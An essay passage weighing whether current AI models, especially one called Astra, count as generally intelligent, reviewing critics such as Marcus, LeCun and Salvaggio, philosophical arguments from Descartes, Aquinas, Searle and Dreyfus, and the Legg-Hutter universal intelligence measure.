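Chen and colleagues say that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that humans too have false memories and confidently assert them. Freschi thinks this comparison relies on an ambiguity in the word "hallucination". In her view, the model picks the wrong statistical match rather than hallucinating, so its mistakes can be completely unlike a person's. Another reader adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is thin, and her errors would probably fall there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

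This matters in practice even if strange errors are compatible with intelligence. We can work with a colleague who is bad at dates because we know to check them. Knowing one's own limits is also part of metacognition, one of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues found lacked good tests.

Marcus believes the errors have a structural cause. In a talk reported by R&D World, he gave examples of models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who trusted them. He says such systems often fail on tasks outside their training data, a problem he first wrote about in 1998. OpenAI's Greg Brockman agrees that performance is uneven, calling the technology "very jagged", but he expects its weakest performance to keep improving until it is good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer.

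In the GPT-3 era, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* observed that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Gary Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both could be right. Fixing the published examples doesn't show that a model will handle the next unpublished one, though a long record of fixes makes it less likely that a new failure marks a permanent limit.

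The mathematical results do little to settle whether models are reliable. A model working in Lean can make many mistakes and still reach a proof, because the checker rejects faulty steps and the model can try others, but nothing similar checks the plans for a wedding. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Similarly, thezvi found that the November version of Astra solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, although he reports that most other users were also negative. Together with Astra's failures on multi-step office work, it makes reliability the best-supported of the doubts about missing abilities.

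### Signs of thought made to order

A model could pass tests of all these abilities without satisfying the critic Eryk Salvaggio. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) attacks functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that the industry has turned this philosophical idea into a design goal. Engineers optimise a model to produce language that looks like the product of thought, and then people cite that language as evidence that the model thinks. He calls it circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then evaluate it by those tests. Similarly, if a forger adjusts his notes until they pass a copy of the bank's scanner, the bank can no longer learn much by scanning them.

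Salvaggio's argument works well against fluent conversation but badly where a successful imitation is the real thing. He concedes this for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of mathematics, since a fake proof that passes every check is a proof. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the autumn's theorems.

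They also count against his further claim that a human reader supplies the understanding at both ends, and that the powers people attribute to a language model therefore don't come from within it. No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, so a reader's generous interpretation can't be what makes it correct.

Some of Salvaggio's other examples are about experience. He asks how a model could write about police brutality as if it had felt a baton in its back, and says that a machine can give a lonely person language but not presence. These are good reasons to keep machines out of certain roles, but they concern consciousness and companionship more than competence. He describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, so he and Chen and colleagues disagree partly about what the word means. He acknowledges that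 people can also seem to understand more than they do. He says he could brief an audience on astrophysics without mastering it, and that listeners who knew no better might think he was an expert.

### A term that suits its sellers

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies trying to build it. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That threshold is precise, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since a mediocre product could reach it with a captive market and an excellent one could miss it because a competitor was cheaper.

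Hanna and Bender think the vagueness is politically useful. If people believe that a general intelligence is coming, they may trust it to solve homelessness or climate change, and accept public spending on the industry and limits on its regulation. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

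Other critics share part of this complaint. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Salvaggio co-wrote, argues that such a contested term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. *Turing cycles* suggests that people needed the term "AGI" only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover every kind of machine learning.

This is a good argument against trusting an announcement, but it can't show that no machine has general intelligence. Once someone states a definition, we can ask whether Astra meets it, regardless of who profits from the answer. Hanna and Bender's argument has the same weakness as the charge of exceptionalism. Both explain what people say by what they stand to gain, which isn't evidence of what the machine can do.

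Their description of chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, is also out of date, because it covers how engineers begin to train the models but leaves out the range of what the models do. Bender had earlier helped to popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used it ironically in the title of a post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and added a note for readers who thought he meant it as an insult.

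### Where Marcus and LeCun stand now

Marcus has conceded some points about what the machines can do, but not that they are AGI. On the day of Astra's launch, he called it impressive and probably a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was especially pleased that it wrote explicit notes on the objects and rules of each puzzle game it was solving, because he had campaigned for such symbolic models for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected the best results where answers can be checked and plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the following months largely confirmed this.

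In an interview published on 7 November, he went further and claimed that the industry had quietly adopted his approach. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his view that companies have surrounded their neural networks with conventional programming since late 2023, and that ego and fundraising keep them from admitting it. The article cites in support an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Anthropic's programming assistant, which leaked in March, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

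He may be right about how companies build these systems, but that is no reason to deny that the systems are intelligent. If a network and its harness, the software around it, can together do what a general intelligence does, the combination is the candidate for general intelligence. The percentage is also weak evidence of which part does the thinking. By Infobae's own account, the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. And Astra wrote its own symbolic notes, which is rather different from a programmer supplying the rules.

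In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. If it had, he argued, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process for months. But needing guidance doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, since doctoral students need supervisors for years and nobody doubts that they have it. Marcus has a stronger case when he asks about robustness, because the evidence there still supports him.

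LeCun has changed his position less. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July. In October he told an audience in Seoul that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world is not. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026), his evidence is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive in a few hours. His company is working on "world models", systems that learn physical laws and causes well enough to predict an action's effects.

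The teenage driver is a less impressive example than he seems, because by LeCun's own arithmetic he has gathered visual data for some sixteen years before his first lesson. Chen and colleagues would add that a system has a world model if it can say what would happen if things were different, which language models often can. But describing what will happen when a glass tips over is easier than catching it, and anyone who counts catching it as a cognitive task will agree with LeCun that a large gap remains. The Riemann proof is no evidence against his view, since he had granted beforehand that language models excel at mathematics, but a robot that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would count against it.

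## The view that human intellect really is different in kind

Even a robot that could tidy any kitchen would not persuade everyone, because some philosophers think that a machine could match people at every task and still not think as people do. Others have argued that no machine could match us at every task. These views are older than the computer, and we can assess the arguments for them without asking what their defenders would like to be true. Four arguments have been especially influential: Descartes's tests for telling people from machines, the Thomist argument from abstract concepts, John Searle's Chinese room, and the argument that intelligence needs a living body.

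### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes described the human body as a machine made by God. He argued that if someone built a machine with the organs and appearance of an ape, we could not tell it from a real ape. But he thought we could tell that a machine was not a person, even if it looked and moved like one.

Descartes thought a machine could not hold a conversation, because it could not vary its words to answer whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He could easily imagine a machine that spoke words, and even one that asked what we wanted when we touched it in one place and cried out in pain when we touched it in another.

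Descartes also argued that a machine would fail at some tasks, however well it did at others. He called reason "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas he thought a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He therefore judged it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough organs to act in all of life's situations as we do. Since people can act in all of them, he concluded that they have something no mechanism has, a rational soul, which can't arise from matter and which God has to create.

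*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) points out that this standard has little to do with cleverness, since Descartes was looking for something all humans share, so the relevant evidence is small talk rather than the Riemann proof. Machines have done well by that measure for years. According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), language models appear to do exactly what Descartes thought inconceivable. In *Language and Thought* (2025), Rothschild makes the more careful claim that models of the GPT-4 generation regularly drew sensible conclusions about causes, numbers, people's aims and much else, though he did not claim that they matched the average person overall. He also argues that they can't just be repeating what they read, because the world doesn't contain enough text to supply a ready-made answer to every question.

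It is less clear that a machine has passed the second test, since "all the occurrences of life" include practical tasks such as cooking. Descartes anticipated the complaint that machines excel at one task and fail at the next. He observed that some animals outdo us at certain tasks but show no skill at many others, and concluded that they have no reason at all, just as a clock measures time better than we can without understanding anything. A model that proves theorems but can't plan a wedding looks rather like his clock. But a clock only tells the time, whereas Astra solves mathematical problems and also does some office work. People's abilities are uneven too, so Descartes can't require equal skill at everything, only some competence in every area. The largest remaining gaps are in physical work.

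If a machine passes both tests, someone who accepts them should conclude that it has reason. He could then give up the claim that reason requires a soul, or say with Turing that God could give a soul to a machine. He could instead reject the tests, but he would then lose Descartes's argument that animals lack reason, which relies on the same two tests. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that Descartes considered apt speech the only reliable outward sign of thought. Someone who rejects that sign would need another ground for thinking that strangers have minds.

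Freire and colleagues suggest how language may have lost its value as a sign of intellect. Until recently only people could talk, so we got used to assuming that words came from a mind, a habit they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They may be right, particularly about brief and friendly chats, but their suggestion doesn't support Descartes's argument. He thought that machines would fail because each action needs its own organ. This is false, since a computer can run any number of programs on the same parts, and a language model uses one network for both law and cookery. The intellect may still be immaterial, but Descartes's reason for thinking so no longer works.

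Descartes was frank about what he had at stake in separating humans from animals. He thought that, apart from denying God, no error does more to lead "feeble minds" away from virtue than believing that animals have souls like ours, because we would then have no more to hope or fear after death than flies and ants. This gave him a motive, but his argument fails because of what he believed about machines, and it would fail for the same reason if he had been indifferent to the afterlife.

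### Abstract concepts and the immaterial intellect

Followers of Aristotle and of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, make a different argument, which doesn't depend on what machines can do. Someone who understands what a triangle is has grasped something that applies to every triangle. But a triangle drawn on paper has a definite size and slightly crooked sides, and so does any mental picture of one. Thomists argue that everything material is particular in this way, while concepts are universal. They conclude that grasping a concept can't be a purely material process, even though people need senses and a brain to supply them with examples. If they are right, no arrangement of chips could understand anything, and neither could a brain alone.

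The obvious reply is that a representation needn't resemble what it represents. The word "heavy" isn't heavy, and one particular pattern in a brain or computer could stand for all triangles if the system uses it that way. Thomists can answer that use never settles exactly what a pattern means. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined a rule that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and gives the answer 5 for everything else. If a machine has only added numbers below 57, its record fits both rules. James Ross, whose argument Feser has defended, concluded that thought is not physical, since our thoughts are definite and physical processes never are. The puzzle is serious, but it isn't obvious how being immaterial would help a mind to mean addition rather than Kripke's other rule. The argument therefore shows at most that everyone has to explain how thoughts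 can have definite meanings.

The Thomist philosopher Edward Feser replied to Chen and colleagues in a February 2026 post, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He doesn't argue there for immateriality, but he starts from the same account of the intellect. He holds that intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics, languages and science follows from this ability, much as water is clear and liquid because of its chemical make-up. On his view, we therefore can't learn what intelligence is from a list of skills, and other things might have the same skills without the same nature.

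He also complains that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence so broadly that a mere simulation would qualify. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite. The complaint is fair if Chen and colleagues want to show that machines understand what they are doing. It is weaker if general intelligence means competence across many tasks, for the same reason that Salvaggio made an exception for programming.

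Feser argues against machine intelligence by comparing it to stage magic. Penn and Teller work by sleight of hand, so we know they aren't doing real magic, however good the show. Similarly, Feser says, computers respond to the physical features of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. More data or a better algorithm would only make the illusion more convincing. He therefore rejects the idea that we should seek the best explanation of what the models do. In his view, we already know how they work, and the rest is a "straightforward conceptual point".

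Feser's comparison with magic is less straightforward than he suggests, because neurons also respond to voltages and chemicals, not to meanings. If a process that is blind to meaning can't produce understanding, then a brain can't produce it either. Thomists accept this, which is why they say that the intellect is more than the brain. But readers who think that brains do understand have no reason to accept the comparison unless they are persuaded that the intellect is immaterial. Feser also treats the evidence unevenly. He says that models' mistakes with an unusual use of a word show that they don't understand it, but that nothing follows when they stop making such mistakes.

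In an earlier essay quoted by Mind Matters (2019), a site that defends human uniqueness, Feser attributed all of a computer's intelligence to its designers and users. A computer built from Tinkertoys, he wrote, is by itself just a lot of moving sticks. This view is harder to apply to language models than to a calculator, whose makers know arithmetic, because, as Rothschild points out, the models' ability to reason and make jokes surprised people inside and outside the field. Parts of the Riemann proof were beyond Alpöge himself, so it is hard to identify a designer or user who already had the intelligence it required. Feser could still maintain that the symbols get their meaning from people, but that doesn't address who solved the problem.

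An anonymous reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Another reader replied that this missed the point, since nothing a machine did could amount to thinking in our sense. Feser names no task in his post that computers will never be able to do, so his argument, as it stands, gives us no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything in particular.

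### The Church's wider sense of intelligence

The Catholic Church draws on the same tradition but puts more emphasis on the body. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture, says that AI researchers understand intelligence functionally, as producing suitable responses, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

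The note uses Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, which is reasoning step by step, and *intellectus*, which is seeing directly that something is true. Both are aspects of one intelligence, and reasoning starts from what we see directly. If Radziwiłł is right that the Riemann proof doesn't explain its result, the proof looks like *ratio* with very little *intellectus*. But the insight may be missing only because of how the proof is presented.

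Unlike Descartes as people usually read him, the Vatican holds that body and soul form a single nature, and that people don't normally know anything without their bodies. It says we can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can. It also counts emotional, moral and religious sensibility, and delight in what is true and beautiful, as parts of intelligence in the full sense.

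Some of the note's remarks about the technology have dated quickly. It described AI systems as typically narrow and said most relied on statistical inference rather than logical deduction, which is a poor description of a model that writes formal proofs. It said only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether a better machine could. Its main claim doesn't depend on these details. Anyone who accepts the Church's wider sense of intelligence can accept all of Astra's scores and still say Astra lacks most of what the word covers. The disadvantage of such a wide sense is that it makes the conclusion easy to reach. A machine that felt no delight would lack intelligence by this standard even if it outperformed every scientist alive, and we would still need another word for the abilities it had.

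Pope Leo XIV has since devoted to AI an encyclical, a more authoritative kind of document. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person". He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and employers.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle did not believe in an immaterial soul. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, published in 1980, he asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle says he would still not understand a word of Chinese. Because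 he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running a program either.

In the later, tidier form of the argument, Searle starts from the premise that programs are purely formal, meaning they handle symbols only by their shape. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. Since shuffling symbols by shape is not enough to give them content, he concludes that running a program is not enough to have a mind. He adds that brains do produce minds, so anything else that produced one would need causal powers at least equal to those of a brain.

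Today's models don't follow a rulebook that someone wrote, but this makes little difference to the argument. A person could do a language model's multiplications with pencil and paper, given a few million years, without learning the language of its answers.

Critics usually reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the characters and his notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Similarly, nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. But his critics can say that his head would now contain two sets of abilities, one for speaking English and one for answering in Chinese, and that the first has no access to the second. If we asked him in Chinese whether he liked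 the weather, the answer would not reflect Searle's own opinion of it.

Searle and his critics disagree about whether shuffling symbols can ever add up to understanding. In his story it seems obvious that it can't, but partly because we imagine a man with a few boxes rather than a process of astronomical size. Our intuitions about such a process may be poor, though they may also be right. The critics have shown that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it, but they haven't shown that the system understands anything.

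Searle also said that simulating a thing doesn't produce it. A computer simulation of a fire, for example, burns nothing down. But a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Searle thought understanding was more like fire, while his critics think it is more like addition. To defend his view, he would need to say which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding, and he never did. Unless we know which powers those are, we can't check whether a chip has them.

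Searle thought that animals had minds, that Martians might have them with a quite different chemistry, and that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant powers of the brain. He considered the human brain itself a machine that thinks, so his argument gives little support to the view that humans are unique.

### The living body

Hubert Dreyfus, another American philosopher, attacked the AI research of the 1960s in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described how people deal with the world before they theorise about it. A waiter carrying soup through a crowded room notices the child who is about to stand up and ignores the pattern on the wallpaper, without consulting a list of facts to find out which matter. Programmers who tried to write such a list would also need rules for deciding when each fact was relevant,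 and then more rules for applying those rules.

Dreyfus concluded that everyday intelligence rests on skills that nobody can spell out in full, and that people have these skills because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people. Since computers have none of these, he expected them to fail wherever common sense was needed. This was a good diagnosis of programs that worked from explicit rules. Dreyfus recognised that neural networks don't work that way, but he doubted they would generalise as we do unless they shared our needs and our kind of body.

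Language models are a severe test of that prediction. When Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answered that the table would tilt and gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. Rothschild offers this only as an illustration, but he also cites wider tests. More surprisingly, he observes that the systems with common sense were the ones trained extensively on language, while those trained without it, for instance on video, had nothing comparable. On Dreyfus's view, we might have expected text to be the least promising source of common sense.

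Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most of the detail and keeps what people care about. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes up almost as much storage as *War and Peace*. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the text is useful only because people with bodies already worked out what matters and wrote it down. This is probably true, and it would explain why models are worse at handling objects than at talking about them. But it concerns where the machine's common sense came from, and a person who learned about glaciers entirely from books can still know a good deal about them.

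*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2023) makes a stronger version of the claim. It says that no digital system could equal our "essentially embodied" mental powers, even in principle, although computers can carry out some operations faster and more accurately. The autumn's mathematics counts heavily against this if those powers include finding proofs. If they include only powers that by definition need a living body, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what machines can do.

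Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity of living things, base their argument on meaning rather than skill. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. The later form of the argument starts from an organism's need to keep itself alive. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching, so its surroundings already have a primitive meaning for it. Enactivists regard thought as a development of this basic concern with survival. On their view, nothing means anything to a language model, because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing and so nothing is good or bad for it.

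*Large Models of What?* (2024), by Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, argues that using language is something people do together, with their bodies and at some risk to themselves, and that the text a model learns from is only a trace of this activity. When someone apologises, for example, they may be forgiven or lose a friend. A model has no friendship at stake when it writes an apology, even though it can write a better one than most people.

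The enactivist claim that understanding requires having something at stake seems right about apologies. It is less convincing about long division, because it is hard to see what a person must have at stake to understand that. Life may not be necessary for understanding even if living things were the first to understand anything, just as birds flew before aeroplanes did. Enactivists would say that this comparison begs the question, since flying doesn't require the flyer to care about anything. But much of their objection would no longer apply to a machine that had to maintain itself to survive, and some researchers in artificial life have tried to work towards building one.

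### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Freire and colleagues recommend judging each of a machine's capacities separately and distinguishing what it does from what it understands or feels. When the arguments are sorted this way, they conflict with the claims made for Astra much less than they seem to.

| Argument | What its defenders deny to machines | Behaviour that could count against it |
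|---|---|---|
| Descartes's tests | Intelligent performance, and therefore reason | Apt conversation, and competence in all of life's situations |
| Feser and the Thomists | Understanding | None |
| The Chinese room | Understanding | None, since Searle assumes perfect answers |
| Dreyfus | Intelligent performance that needs common sense | Coping with unfamiliar practical situations without a body like ours |
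| Enactivism | Understanding, and for some writers consciousness | None by itself, though a self-maintaining machine would weaken the case |

None of these arguments is mainly about consciousness, though people often cite the Chinese room as if it were. Searle later argued that understanding depends on consciousness, but someone can accept the thought experiment without accepting that claim.

Descartes and Dreyfus predicted what machines would be unable to do, and machines can now do much of what they ruled out. The other thinkers' arguments don't depend on performance, so neither a model's success on a benchmark nor its failure bears on them. A Thomist or a follower of Searle who cites Astra's botched workflows is therefore using somebody else's argument. It would be wrong to accuse such people of changing their position as machines improved, because Searle granted the machine perfect Chinese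 in 1980, when no program could manage a decent conversation. Progress on other questions, such as how brains produce understanding or whether a physical process can have a definite meaning, could change their minds.

People who hold this view can consistently agree that a machine has general intelligence, in the sense of broad competence, while denying that it understands anything. They also draw the line in different places. Descartes and the Thomists separate humans from all other earthly creatures, but Searle included animals, and enactivists include bacteria. Wounded human pride is therefore a poor explanation for enactivism, which groups bacteria with humans but excludes Astra.

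## The view that humans can be special without being the only general intelligence

People in the fourth camp think a machine could have general intelligence, and perhaps already has it, without taking away anything that makes humans matter. They don't have to settle whether Astra has general intelligence, because their claim is about what would follow if it did. Their view of humans is similar to an enactivist's view of bacteria, since an enactivist can think that bacteria have something Astra lacks without thinking that they are clever.

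### Seven senses of "special"

Whether they are right depends on what "special" means, and people use the word in at least seven ways.

| Humans are special because they are | Would machine general intelligence contradict this? |
|---|---|
| The only beings with general intelligence | Yes |
| The first beings on Earth to have it | No, since a later arrival doesn't change the order |
| The best at intellectual work | Not by itself, though superintelligence would |
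| Conscious | No, since broad competence doesn't show that a machine has experiences |
| Alive | No |
| Morally important | Only if their importance depends on being the only ones who can reason |
| Irreplaceable as individuals | No, though a way of copying people might |

Machine general intelligence directly contradicts only the claim that nothing besides humans has general intelligence. Someone who treats the seven claims as one will feel that a benchmark score threatens them all.

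Being the best was always a fragile distinction, and it never belonged to most people. Some critics say that a machine can't find a new artistic voice or a new scientific theory. Nick Drozd, commenting on *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the text of a 2024 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, asks how many artists and scientists can. If humans are special because of Shakespeare, nearly all of us are special only by association. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers what the meaning of life would be if AI did everything better than we do. That is a serious question, but a machine could be generally intelligent for years without outperforming us at everything.

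The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, a machine could be as intelligent as any human and feel nothing. But humans would share this difference from machines with other animals, such as mice, so anyone who relies on it has given up human exceptionalism for the weaker claim that humans differ from machines.

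The psychologists Santoro and Monin found that people who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human, so a suspicious reader may find the shift from cleverness to feeling convenient. Yet the idea that feeling matters more is much older than AI. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

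### A definition with no humans in it

Humans would be safe forever as the only general intelligence if "general intelligence" simply meant the human kind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, showed that it needn't. They collected definitions of intelligence from experts, took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

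Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Υ is the sum over every environment that has limited rewards and that a computer could simulate.

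The term 2^(−K) sets the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have seen. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, it accepts only 10, although a more complicated rule also fits those four numbers and gives 58. The weights are meant to reward agents that expect the world to be simple in this way.

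Suppose there are only three environments, with K = 1, 2 and 3. A specialist gets a perfect score in the simplest one and zero in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

| K | Weight | Specialist's score × weight | Generalist's score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 × 0.125 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.0875 |
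| Total | | 0.5 | 0.6125 |

The generalist scores higher overall, even though the specialist beats it in the most heavily weighted environment. Deep Blue would do far worse than this specialist, because chess takes a long description and therefore has little weight. Legg and Hutter observe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers intervened.

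The formula doesn't mention humans, and an agent can have any senses, limbs or internal workings. Even the giant table of stored replies that Maudlin considers unintelligent would get full credit if it performed well. Because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our sense organs, Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score so highly compared with some learning programs. Easwaran, whose doubts about Turing and general intelligence came up earlier, said at Daily Nous that Legg and Hutter make the best case he knows for a universal kind of intelligence.

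Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. People can only approximate K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that building a practical test from the formula isn't straightforward. We therefore can't look up whether a human or Astra ranks higher.

The weights are a bigger problem. If the generalist scored 0.5 everywhere instead of 0.7, its total would fall to 0.4375 and the specialist would beat it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a K of 100 or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments have a K above 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification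 for these weights.

K also depends on the programming language of the descriptions. If another language made the third environment the shortest to describe and the first the longest, the specialist's total would drop from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay the same. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some language puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. They pick a language that gives overwhelming weight to an environment where any departure from that behaviour brings zero reward forever. Such languages are contrived, but they knew of no principled way to single out the natural ones.

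Someone determined to rank humans first could therefore choose a language with short descriptions for whatever humans do well. This makes the measure less neutral than it looks. But it still defines breadth without referring to humans, so it isn't true by definition that only humans have general intelligence.

### Definitions tied to human tasks

Most current definitions of AGI refer to humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Microsoft, which describes AGI as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and Google, which describes it as an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper objects that humans vary enormously in what they can do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison and adds that humans don't meet any formal standard of generality, since they routinely fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine.

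In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague argue that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. They say evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They consider Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

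Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of every finite machine. If general intelligence required competence at everything, nothing would have it, and we couldn't use the term to compare ourselves with Astra. Humans do have it if the requirement is competence across many kinds of task, and saying so isn't circular. Chen and colleagues also reject the demand for universality. Johnson gives their example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, an ability we lack.

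Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people equate human intelligence with generality out of an "urge for self-flattery". Belkin suspects a similar motive in people who won't call machines general. Vanity may well contribute to both beliefs, but it is not a very informative explanation of either, because it could explain such different views.

Defining general intelligence by the tasks humans can do guarantees that humans have it, but not that only humans do, because a machine may learn those tasks too. Whether a machine qualifies also depends heavily on which tasks the definition includes, and the hardest ones to decide on are those that involve the body.

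### Whether a general intelligence needs a body

In a passage quoted by a reader at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that motor skills are separable from general intelligence, and that critics require only AI to have a body.

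The most damaging objection here is Story's, that the article's own definition of general intelligence is human-centred. The definition requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and Story counts motor control among the core cognitive abilities of humans. The alien lacks motor control, so it might be intelligent without being a general intelligence under that definition. Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, likewise objects that the examples establish intelligence when the article has to establish general intelligence. He adds that Hawking was nothing like a brain in a vat, because Hawking had a body and ran his own life, with technical help.

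Chen and colleagues could answer that moving about isn't a cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares machines with well-educated people, explicitly takes this view and leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. But threading a needle takes judgement as well as steady fingers. Chen and colleagues could also point to the word "almost" and say that a general intelligence may lack one ability if it has nearly all the others. This fits Hawking well, since he lost the use of his limbs but could still do physics. It fits a language model less well if physical skill is a large part of what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues would accept neither answer. They fault Hassabis's definition for seeming to exclude physical tasks such as walking, and they take the coffee test as a sign that language alone is not enough for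 intelligence.

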